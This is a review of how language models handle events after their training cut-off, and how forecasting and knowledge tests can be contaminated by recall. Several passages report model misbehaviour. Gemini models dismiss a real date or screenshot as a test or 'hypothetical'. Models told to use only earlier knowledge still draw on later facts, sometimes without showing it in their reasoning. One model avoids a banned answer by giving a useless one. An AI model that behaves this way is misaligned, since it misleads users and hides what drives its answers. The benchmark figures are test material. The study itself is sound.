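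The scores below measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Match with the 2022 answer | Best match with any answer from 2000 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, and the prompt raised it almost as much. The last column hardly changed, so the model was choosing differently among answers it had already learned. That column somewhat overstates what the model had learned, because the questions have about 16 different answers on average and a guess can easily match one of them. In a control experiment, fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not shift the model towards recent answers, so practice with the question format doesn't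 explain the gain.

None of these methods can supply a fact from after the training text ends. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model to various years, it did best at 2019 and had difficulty even with 2022, perhaps because the training text contained too little about the latest facts. The adaptive method's one advantage for questions about later events is that it labels each answer with its year, so the reader can at least see that the answer may be old.

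### How often models search

A model has to search for information about an event after its cut-off. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether five commercial models search when they need to. They used GPT-4o-mini to draft 400 multiple-choice questions about technology, health, business and entertainment. Half were about widely known facts, and the other half depended on news articles from 17–18 November 2025. One of the news questions was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included the option "not enough information".

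The table gives results with search available. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the program recorded a search for every answer from that model, whether or not the model had searched.

| Model | Searched on well-known facts | Searched on news questions | News questions right | Searched when the news question had a time cue | Searched when it had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% | 98% | 82% |
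| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 26% | 62% | 66% |

Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched, but it didn't search on 152 others. On 90 of those it chose "not enough information", even though a search could have supplied the information.

The last two columns show that a question's wording affects whether models search. A time cue is a word or date such as "recent", "November" or "2025". GPT-5 mini failed to search on almost one in five news questions that had no time cue. Since 58% of the news questions had a cue and only one of the 200 others did, the models could do well partly by reacting to cues. A user who asks about last week's event without a time cue may get a worse result than these averages suggest.

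Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge faults in the study. They told the models to search only for current or obscure information, but a programming error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving this instruction. Some answer keys are wrong, and some questions are guessable. Without search, the models answered 69–79% of news questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. All five models are also well behind current ones, so the rates may no longer apply, though the effect of wording is worth checking in any model.

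### What a date in the prompt changes

Telling a model today's date is an easy but partial fix. It usually corrects the year the model gives when asked, and it can bring out a newer answer that the model has stored but doesn't give by default, as *Set the Clock* and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* both found. It may also help the model detect when it needs to search, but the results on time cues are about how the question is worded and don't test this directly.

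Giving a model the current date doesn't tell it what has happened since its cut-off. Walters and colleagues included the date in every prompt, but models with search still gave outdated answers, mostly when they relied on the short previews in the search results. Across seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For open-weight models answering sports questions, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

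In one task, the models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts. The prompt contained both the date and the task, so the gain may have little to do with the date. The result does suggest that instructions lose some of their effect once long search results follow them.

Including the date in a prompt can even backfire. In one of Kaufman's examples, Gemini 3 took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it with a made-up scenario. A date supplied by the user may carry even less weight. In the forum post *Time craziness from the past*, a user sent Gemini 2.5 a phone screenshot showing a date in March 2025, and the model called it "hypothetical". Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, reports that the same model gave the right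 date in Google's chatbot and the wrong one in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. A reply attributes the difference to the chatbot's search and other tools, but such tools don't guarantee the right year either. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?"* (2025) reports that the AI summaries in Google Search still gave the year as 2024 in May 2025.

A model needs both its cut-off and today's date to work out how much time has passed, but models often misstate their cut-offs. A better prompt would include both dates, a note that unfamiliar events between them may well be real, and an instruction to search before contradicting the user. This recommendation follows from the failures above, but none of these studies measured how much it helps.

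### Finding the step that failed

If a model with search gets a recent event wrong, its log of searches and opened pages is the best guide to the cause.

| What the log shows | Fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Missing search | Tell the model to search, or search automatically |
| A search, but no result with the current answer | Failed search | Change the query or the sources |
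| The current answer on a page that the model didn't open | Unread result | Have the model open pages before answering |
| The current answer in text that the model received, and a reply that contradicts it | Disbelieved or overridden result | State both dates, and remove older pages |

ChatGPT most likely denied the Maduro raid because it didn't search the web. Models also often fail when they do search. In *Look It Up* (2025, later updated with tests from August 2026), Kale asked four models 288 questions about facts that had changed after their cut-offs, such as who currently runs a company. The models usually searched, but only 61–71% of their answers were right. With a separate program that used Google Search, the same models scored 85–91%, so the answers were on the web. Kale blames most failures on poorly worded queries and a bad choice of sources. The limit of two searches per question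 probably also lowered the models' scores.

The choice of sources seems to matter at least as much in law. On 115 questions about law after the cut-off, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports scores between 0.25 and 0.67 for web search, and between 0.78 and 0.88 for retrieval from a curated collection of laws.

It is harder to tell when a model received a search result and then overrode it, because the reply looks the same as one given without a search. Walters and colleagues examined the internal processing of three open-weight models as they answered questions about footballers who had changed clubs. The prompt contained a list of facts naming the old club and a current Wikipedia page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club led in some of the later layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had therefore affected the model's processing without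 deciding the answer. The model may have taken the old club from the list in the prompt rather than from its stored knowledge.

A fault in the test software can also look like disbelief. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's program recorded 79 news questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to search and then abstained. In 31 of these, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. That looks like Gemini 3's behaviour, but the researchers suspect the search results never reached the step that produced the final answer. Testers should therefore check the exact text that this step received.

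Most users of commercial chatbots can't see a full log, but they can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by repeating the question with an instruction to search the web. If the answer is then correct, the original fault was probably a missing search. If it is still wrong, the user can paste in a current, reliable page. A correct answer now points to a failed search or an unread result, and another wrong one suggests that the model is overriding the evidence. Each step needs a new conversation, so that earlier denials don't influence the reply, and several repetitions, because the model may search on one attempt and not on the next.

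## Designing tests that a model cannot pass by recall

A question about an event after a model's cut-off can test how well the model reasons, because the model can't have stored the answer and has to work it out. A right answer to a question about an earlier event may come from reasoning, memory or both.

The problem is worst in forecasting. Waiting for real events takes months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask the model to predict, as of a past date, an outcome they already know, such as whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. The test can be contaminated even if nobody published the question, because news reports from 2024 contain the answer.

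Testers have tried three ways to prevent a model from passing by recall: using only questions from after its cut-off, telling it to ignore what it learned after a chosen date, and training a model only on text from before that date.

### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

*LiveCodeBench* (2024), an early example of the first approach, collects programming-contest problems published since May 2023. Each problem has a date, so a tester can score a model separately on problems published before and after its cut-off. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, around its official cut-off.

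Memory is the obvious explanation, and two details support it. The drops occurred mainly on problems from LeetCode, one of several contest sites in the collection, and most other models showed no sharp change in any month. If LeetCode had started setting harder problems, those models should have struggled too.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, turned that second check into a formal test. They compared each model with a group of models that had 2025 cut-offs and looked for a sudden change in its relative score around a given date. GPT-4o's relative score fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cut-off, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own, April 2024. Neither model's score dropped significantly at any of the other five dates tested for it.

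Without a comparison group, the before-and-after check can suggest contamination where there is none. Zhang and Stadie showed this with ForecastBench, a regularly refreshed set of questions about future events. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after the model's cut-off, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. They then split these questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which testers usually read as a sign of contamination.

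A model's score probably declines with distance from its cut-off because its background knowledge becomes outdated. Training data that ends in December can show who was winning a war that month, which helps the model predict events in February, but much less so events in August. The score therefore declines even if the model has memorised nothing. Later questions may also be harder, or about different subjects.

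A score that stays steady across the cut-off doesn't prove that a model isn't relying on recall. Zhang and Stadie cite a study in which scores didn't fall at the cut-off on questions written or reworded by a language model, although the tested models had been exposed to the material. They also prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate memory from legitimate recent knowledge, because any pattern of scores before the cut-off could come from a model with no memory of the outcomes or from one with a great deal. The tester needs something from outside the test, such as a second model or a reason to expect a sudden jump at one exact date.

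### The same confusion in membership tests

Membership-inference tests estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One common score, Min-K% Prob, is the average log probability of the 20% of tokens in the text that the model rated least likely. Text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens, so its score should be higher.

To check such a method, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that weren't. If they simply use old texts for the first group and texts from after the cut-off for the second, the groups also differ in age. A program could then tell many of the texts apart by searching for recent years and new names, without using the model.

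In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that membership tests barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile. They traced earlier successes to comparisons between groups of texts from different periods.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested two scores meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They applied them to 429 statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve, dated from 2000 to 2026. The scores mostly sorted the documents by period and type. The researchers could check the results for one model, OLMo 2, because its training text has a public search index. The latest document with an exact match in the index was dated 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's reported cut-off. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the Min-K% score did not separate those in the index from those outside it.

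Testers should search the training text if they can. If the text is private, a membership score is useful only for comparing documents of the same age and kind, and even then it may not help much.

### Subtracting an older model's change

As with FinCutBench's monthly questions, an older model that can't know the answers in either period shows whether the later questions are harder. The tester can then subtract any fall in its score:

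net change = (new model after − new model before) − (older model after − older model before).

Li and colleagues tested four models on the quarterly earnings of 50 large US companies. For each model, they compared results published before the date range that FinCutBench had given for the end of that model's knowledge with results published after that range. The older model was Qwen2.5-72B.

In the recall task, the model received only the name of a company and a quarter and had to give the earnings per share. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. In the forecasting task, the model received data from the company's previous four quarters, the company's guidance and other material available the day before the quarter began. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's changes can be calculated from the other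 figures.

| | Before | After | Sol's change | Older model's change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings recalled correctly, % | 87.33 | 31.33 | −56.00 | −9.33 | −46.67 |
| Forecast error, in ten-thousandths of the share price | 13.83 | 30.25 | +16.42 | +17.18 | −0.76 |

Sol's recall fell by 56 points and the older model's fell by 9.33 on the same questions, so 46.67 points of the fall are specific to Sol. Sol still got 31% right after the cut-off, probably because some companies' earnings are predictable.

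The forecasts look quite different. For a share priced at $100, Sol's average error rose from about 14 cents to 30 cents because the later quarters were harder to predict. The older model's error rose by slightly more, and the net change was not significant. Without the older model for comparison, Sol's increase would have looked like strong evidence that it had been relying on memory.

Sol knew most of the earlier results when asked directly, but its forecasts showed no measurable benefit. Telling it to do whatever it takes to be accurate made no clear difference. Perhaps the model relied on the accounts in the prompt rather than the stored figure. The test may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Arunkumar and colleagues had the same problem with forecasts of US economic growth. Models trained on data from the forecast period were at most a few per cent better, but 50 quarters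 of data could reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 9–13%.

In a third task, Li and colleagues asked the models to sort 30 stocks and funds into groups with high, medium and low expected returns for the coming month. Relative to the older model, the newer models' average ranking quality fell significantly after the cut-off for US assets but not for Chinese ones. The US result is hard to attribute to memory alone, because all four newer models ranked the assets worse than the older model did after the cut-off. Losing the advantage of recall should only have brought them down to about the older model's level. The period after the cut-off was also only three months long for three of the four models.

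### Choosing the model to subtract

The subtraction works only if the passing of time would affect both models in the same way. A very weak or old model is a poor choice because its background knowledge is already out of date throughout and can get little worse. The newer model's knowledge goes out of date after its cut-off, and the result then wrongly includes this decline as lost memory.

Zhang and Stadie showed the danger with a Qwen3.5 model. They found no significant sign of memory when they compared it with GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance because its scores changed over time in a similar way. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055, about as large as the false alarms in their first experiment. Qwen2.5-72B is nearly two years older than Sol, so the same bias could affect FinCutBench. That bias would tend to exaggerate the role of memory, which makes the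 absence of an effect on earnings forecasts more convincing.

They also tested their methods on a case where they knew whether the model had seen the outcomes. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news articles about forecasting questions, except that the articles stated the outcomes for only one copy. At the artificial cut-off, that copy's score dropped by 0.052. The other copy's score dropped by 0.012, which was not a significant change.

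On real models, the method flagged one case, GPT-5.5, whose forecasts got worse by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off relative to forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models had made before the events happened. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only 60 questions came before the cut-off, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller, non-significant result.

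### Telling the model to forget

The second approach would be far more convenient if it worked, because a tester could take any question from the past and tell the model to use only what people knew at the time.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with and without the instruction. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' cut-offs and 276 after the latest. If the instruction worked, models given it should do equally well on both sets.

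The measure was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling the models to forget closed 48% of the gap between the two sets.

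Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. The three models trained specifically for reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067), even though nearly 99% of their written reasoning made no reference to later events. Some answers openly cited later events. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with certainty and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it was supposed to treat as unknown.

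The 52% figure may be somewhat too high. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have to forecast about a year ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones, so it should do somewhat worse on the later ones anyway. The human comparison can't correct for this because the forecasters made their predictions soon after each question opened.

Another comparison avoids the difficulty by giving two models the same questions. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cut-off but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Some of its advantage on the 2024 questions may come from fresher background knowledge, but memory of the outcomes is probably the main cause.

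### Why a faint memory matters

Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's forecast. If a model would have given an event a 60% chance without any memory of the outcome, and a vague memory that it happened moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 80%, the model's error as measured by the Brier score falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

In general, if memory moves the forecast a share w of the way to the truth, the remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, and its square is (1 − w)² times as large. Memory therefore removes a share

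1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of the original score. Even w = 0.3 removes 51%. Zhang and Stadie derived this rule and checked it on their two trained copies. It predicted the benefit fairly well except on the hardest questions, where it was too high.

The rule helps explain why reasoning that shows no sign of recall is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. A model that remembers the outcome can raise its forecast from 60% to 80% without mentioning the outcome, and a reader would see nothing wrong with the reasoning. The benefit is also largest where a forecast made without recall would have been furthest from the truth, so recall inflates a model's score most on the surprising events that a forecasting test is meant to include.

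### When instructions help and when they don't

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on a wider range of tasks. Every prompt gave a past date as the present, and some also told the model not to use later information. For stock prices and event dates, the researchers counted only cases in which the model could answer correctly when the prompt didn't restrict it to the past, since a model can't leak information it doesn't have.

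The table shows how often the models used later information, first with the date alone and then with the added instruction.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Give the date of an event one week ahead | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Give the date of an event one year ahead | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
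| List facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| List notable research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction seems to have worked very well at preventing leakage in GPT-4o's share price predictions, but the predictions became almost useless. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491. A model can avoid a prohibited answer by giving a bad one, so a low leakage rate alone doesn't show that it is reasoning from the permitted information.

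Some of the high figures also have explanations other than recall. A question about an event one week ahead reveals that the event will happen, so a model that picks one of the next seven days at random will be right about one time in seven. In one of the paper's examples, the model is told to assume that it is July 2014 and list the best papers "published in 2014", wording that could easily lead it to include papers from that autumn. But guessing can't explain a rate of 98%.

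The more recent *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a prompt that had the model write two short sentences before its answer. The first restated its pretended cut-off, and the second gave a relevant fact from before that date, with its year. The test covered Llama 3.3 70B and 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards. The cut-off was set between zero and nine years before each event, and the model had to say whether the event had ever occurred. It answered correctly 72.0% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 89.5% of the time with the two added sentences.

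But the correct answer to all of these questions was "no", so a model that became more likely to say "no" to everything would also score higher. A harder test used multiple-choice questions in which later events affect the answer only indirectly.

| Correct under the pretended cut-off | Ordinary instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Two recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
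| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Recall sentences helped all three models, while step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the model bring up facts from after the cut-off. Even with recall sentences, about a third of the answers still broke the rule, and none of these tests measured forecasting. Since even a faint memory can distort a forecast, the recall-sentence prompt is better suited to historical role-play than to a backtest.

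### Hiding or changing the date

A tester can also remove the clues that tell a model which period a question is about. Jia measured how much difference this makes in HindsightBench. Each of its 258 prompts contains US economic data for one month, exactly as it stood at the time, and asks for eight predictions about the market. Jia prepared four versions of each prompt:

- **Revealed:** the date and other background information are included.
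- **Date only:** the date is included, but the other identifying details are not.
- **Masked:** both the date and the identifying details are missing.
- **False date:** the data are real, but carry a date five and a half years off.

He then compared the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those around the 2008 financial crash, with the share in 36 calm months. In the masked version, Qwen3.6-27B's share was 3.5 percentage points lower in the crisis months than in the calm ones. With the date added, it was about 16 points higher. The economic data were identical in both versions, so the date alone accounts for the 19.3-point difference.

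False dates had an even more striking effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which became pessimistic about ordinary data labelled as coming from a crisis and much less pessimistic about real crisis data with a harmless label. Scoring its predictions by the false dates instead of the true ones changed the result by 49.5 points.

All six models from 2026 responded to the date, as did four of the five from 2025. None of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure did. It isn't clear why, because the newer models also had more recent training text, and with so few models it is hard to separate the effect of that text from the effect of other differences between the models.

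This experiment shows that dates activate what a model knows about a period, but some of that knowledge is legitimate to use. Someone forecasting in October 2008 would have known that Lehman Brothers collapsed in September. A change in the predictions therefore doesn't prove that the model used knowledge of the outcome. The false-date results are stronger evidence that the model was relying on its memory of events, since the data it was given suggested a different outcome.

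Masking is a reasonable precaution for data-based forecasts, but it has to cover more than the date. For GPT-5.4 mini, the other background details had a larger effect (19.4 points) than the date (14.4). Masking does not help with most questions about news, because details such as the name of an election reveal the period. It also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a model may recognise the month from the figures alone. Qwen3.6-27B recognised only 9% of the months, but other models did better.

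### Training only on text up to a date

The third approach is to train the model only on text written before the events it is tested on. A model trained only on text from before 2015, for example, can't recall what happened in 2016, however it is prompted.

For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text, sorted by crawl date so that no page can be newer than its label. Training one model took about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours. At two dollars an hour, that is about $4,000 per model, or $48,000 for all twelve.

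Post-training was harder to keep free of later facts, because ordinary sets of instructions and answers come from people or models that know about later events, and a stray fact is difficult to spot. Yan and colleagues therefore had a current model write about 60,000 questions and answers for each year from that year's web pages. The model could use only words from the source page and common function words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program discarded pairs that broke this rule. As a check, they measured the trained models' perplexity on dated news headlines, and it began to rise at each model's cut-off year.

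These models can be used to measure how much knowledge of the future improves predictions. Yan and colleagues used them to classify 61,290 headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. For each headline, they compared a model trained up to the year before with the 2024 model, whose training text included material from after the event. They then simulated buying shares with good news and selling those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20 with the earlier models and 3.65 with the 2024 model, so hindsight helped, but most of the apparent skill remained without it.

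### What date-limited models give up

The main drawback is limited ability. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, so it did no better than guessing. Other models of its size did little better, so the limits come mostly from the small size that a university can afford.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, tried to close the gap with a larger model, which has 4 billion weights. They trained it on a trillion tokens in date order and saved a copy after each year's text. This takes less computing than training a new model for every year, but the early copies have been trained on less text. The 2024 copy averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and reasoning, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. On the four of these tests for which the paper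 lists DatedGPT's scores, their model averaged about 60% and DatedGPT about 53%.

Kelly and colleagues' model scored 11 points below Gemma, and a version of Gemma with a quarter as many weights scored slightly higher than their model (58.5%). Their conclusion that avoiding hindsight reduces performance "very little" therefore understates the loss. Their argument that the gap comes from scale and not from the date limit itself is stronger. Nobody has yet trained a date-limited model with anything like the resources of a leading 2026 model.

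An earlier cut-off leaves even less text to train on. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, and includes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Talkie-1930 scored 20.3 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Size is again part of the reason, since an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored only 25.5.

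Testing a weak model can still be useful. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe the results of ChronoGPT, their family of date-limited models, as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If a model that knows nothing of the future can predict an outcome with a given accuracy, then the outcome is at least that predictable. But the result doesn't carry over to stronger models, so a bank can't find out how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts by testing a model with 4 billion weights.

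Such models are also good for measuring what a model can score without memory. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cut-off could not have known about the quarters from 2012 to 2024, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.60 on them, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Its answering habits probably happened to match some periods. A modern model that scored 0.60 on such a test would therefore show no sign of memory, even though its score was above 0.5.

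### Choosing a design

The best design depends on what the tester wants to learn.

| Purpose | Design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how well a current model forecasts | Record its forecasts before the events happen | Results take weeks or months |
| Measure reasoning on new problems quickly | Use problems published after the cut-off | There may be few, and they may differ in difficulty |
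| Estimate how much memory inflates an existing score | Compare the change at the cut-off with that of a similar model | A badly matched model gives a false result |
| Backtest a method over many past years | Use a different date-limited model for each year | The models are small and weak |
| Find out whether a dated prompt brings back memories | Compare revealed, masked and false dates | The result is not a measure of skill |
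| Keep a historical character or scene in period | Tell the model to forget, and add recall sentences | Some later knowledge will slip through |

Only the first two designs and date-limited training are safe for a published claim about forecasting ability. Telling the model to forget is not an adequate substitute, because a tester can't tell how much memory remains. If only old questions are available, it is better to report the score as a mixture of skill and memory than as a forecast.

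Jia's audit is the cheapest way to check whether a particular use needs one of the safe designs. A full run cost $19–30 for two mid-priced commercial models. A company that plans a backtest could first run the audit on its own type of prompt. A clear response to dates would be a warning, but a model that shows none could still remember individual outcomes.

### When a new model's cut-off overtakes the test

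Tests of this kind stop working once newer models have training data that covers the answers. All 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* were settled by the end of 2025, but the nine models in the study could not have answered more than half of them by recall. Claude Fable 5.1, with a cut-off of June 2026, could have learned the answers to all of them in training, so even an excellent score would be very weak evidence that it can answer such questions without recall.

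The newest models have the fewest usable questions, because the least time has passed since their cut-offs. Comparing models restricts the choice further, because a fair question has to date from after the latest cut-off in the group. Adding one new model can remove most of the usable questions from the comparison.

Old scores remain valid for the old models, but they aren't comparable with a new model's score on the same questions. The tester needs fresh questions and should also give them to at least one older model. If the older model scores 60% on the old set and 50% on the new one, the new set is probably harder, and a new model's 55% on the new set may be an improvement. This comparison is only approximate, because the older model's knowledge will also be more out of date by then.

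Some tests are designed to keep up with later cut-offs. Li and colleagues add a new month of questions to FinCutBench in the second half of the following month. For changed facts, AntiLeakBench can generate new questions from Wikidata after each new cut-off. Jia calculates a separate test period for each model and keeps the old results under their original dates. Without separate periods, a test can include months that a model already knows. One model appeared to recognise the dates of 69% of the months after a fixed calendar cut-off, but its knowledge extended into more than half of that period. For the months after its knowledge ended, the figure was 38%, based on only eight answers.

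Forecasts recorded in advance stay useful for longer than the test questions themselves. If a model states a probability in December 2026 for an event in March 2027, later training cannot contaminate that answer, as long as the tester stores it with its date and the exact model version. The same question becomes useless for testing a model trained in the summer of 2027, but the old forecast can still provide a clean comparison, as the archived GPT-5 forecasts did for GPT-5.5. A tester who expects to compare future models should therefore start collecting forecasts now, before knowing which comparisons will be needed.
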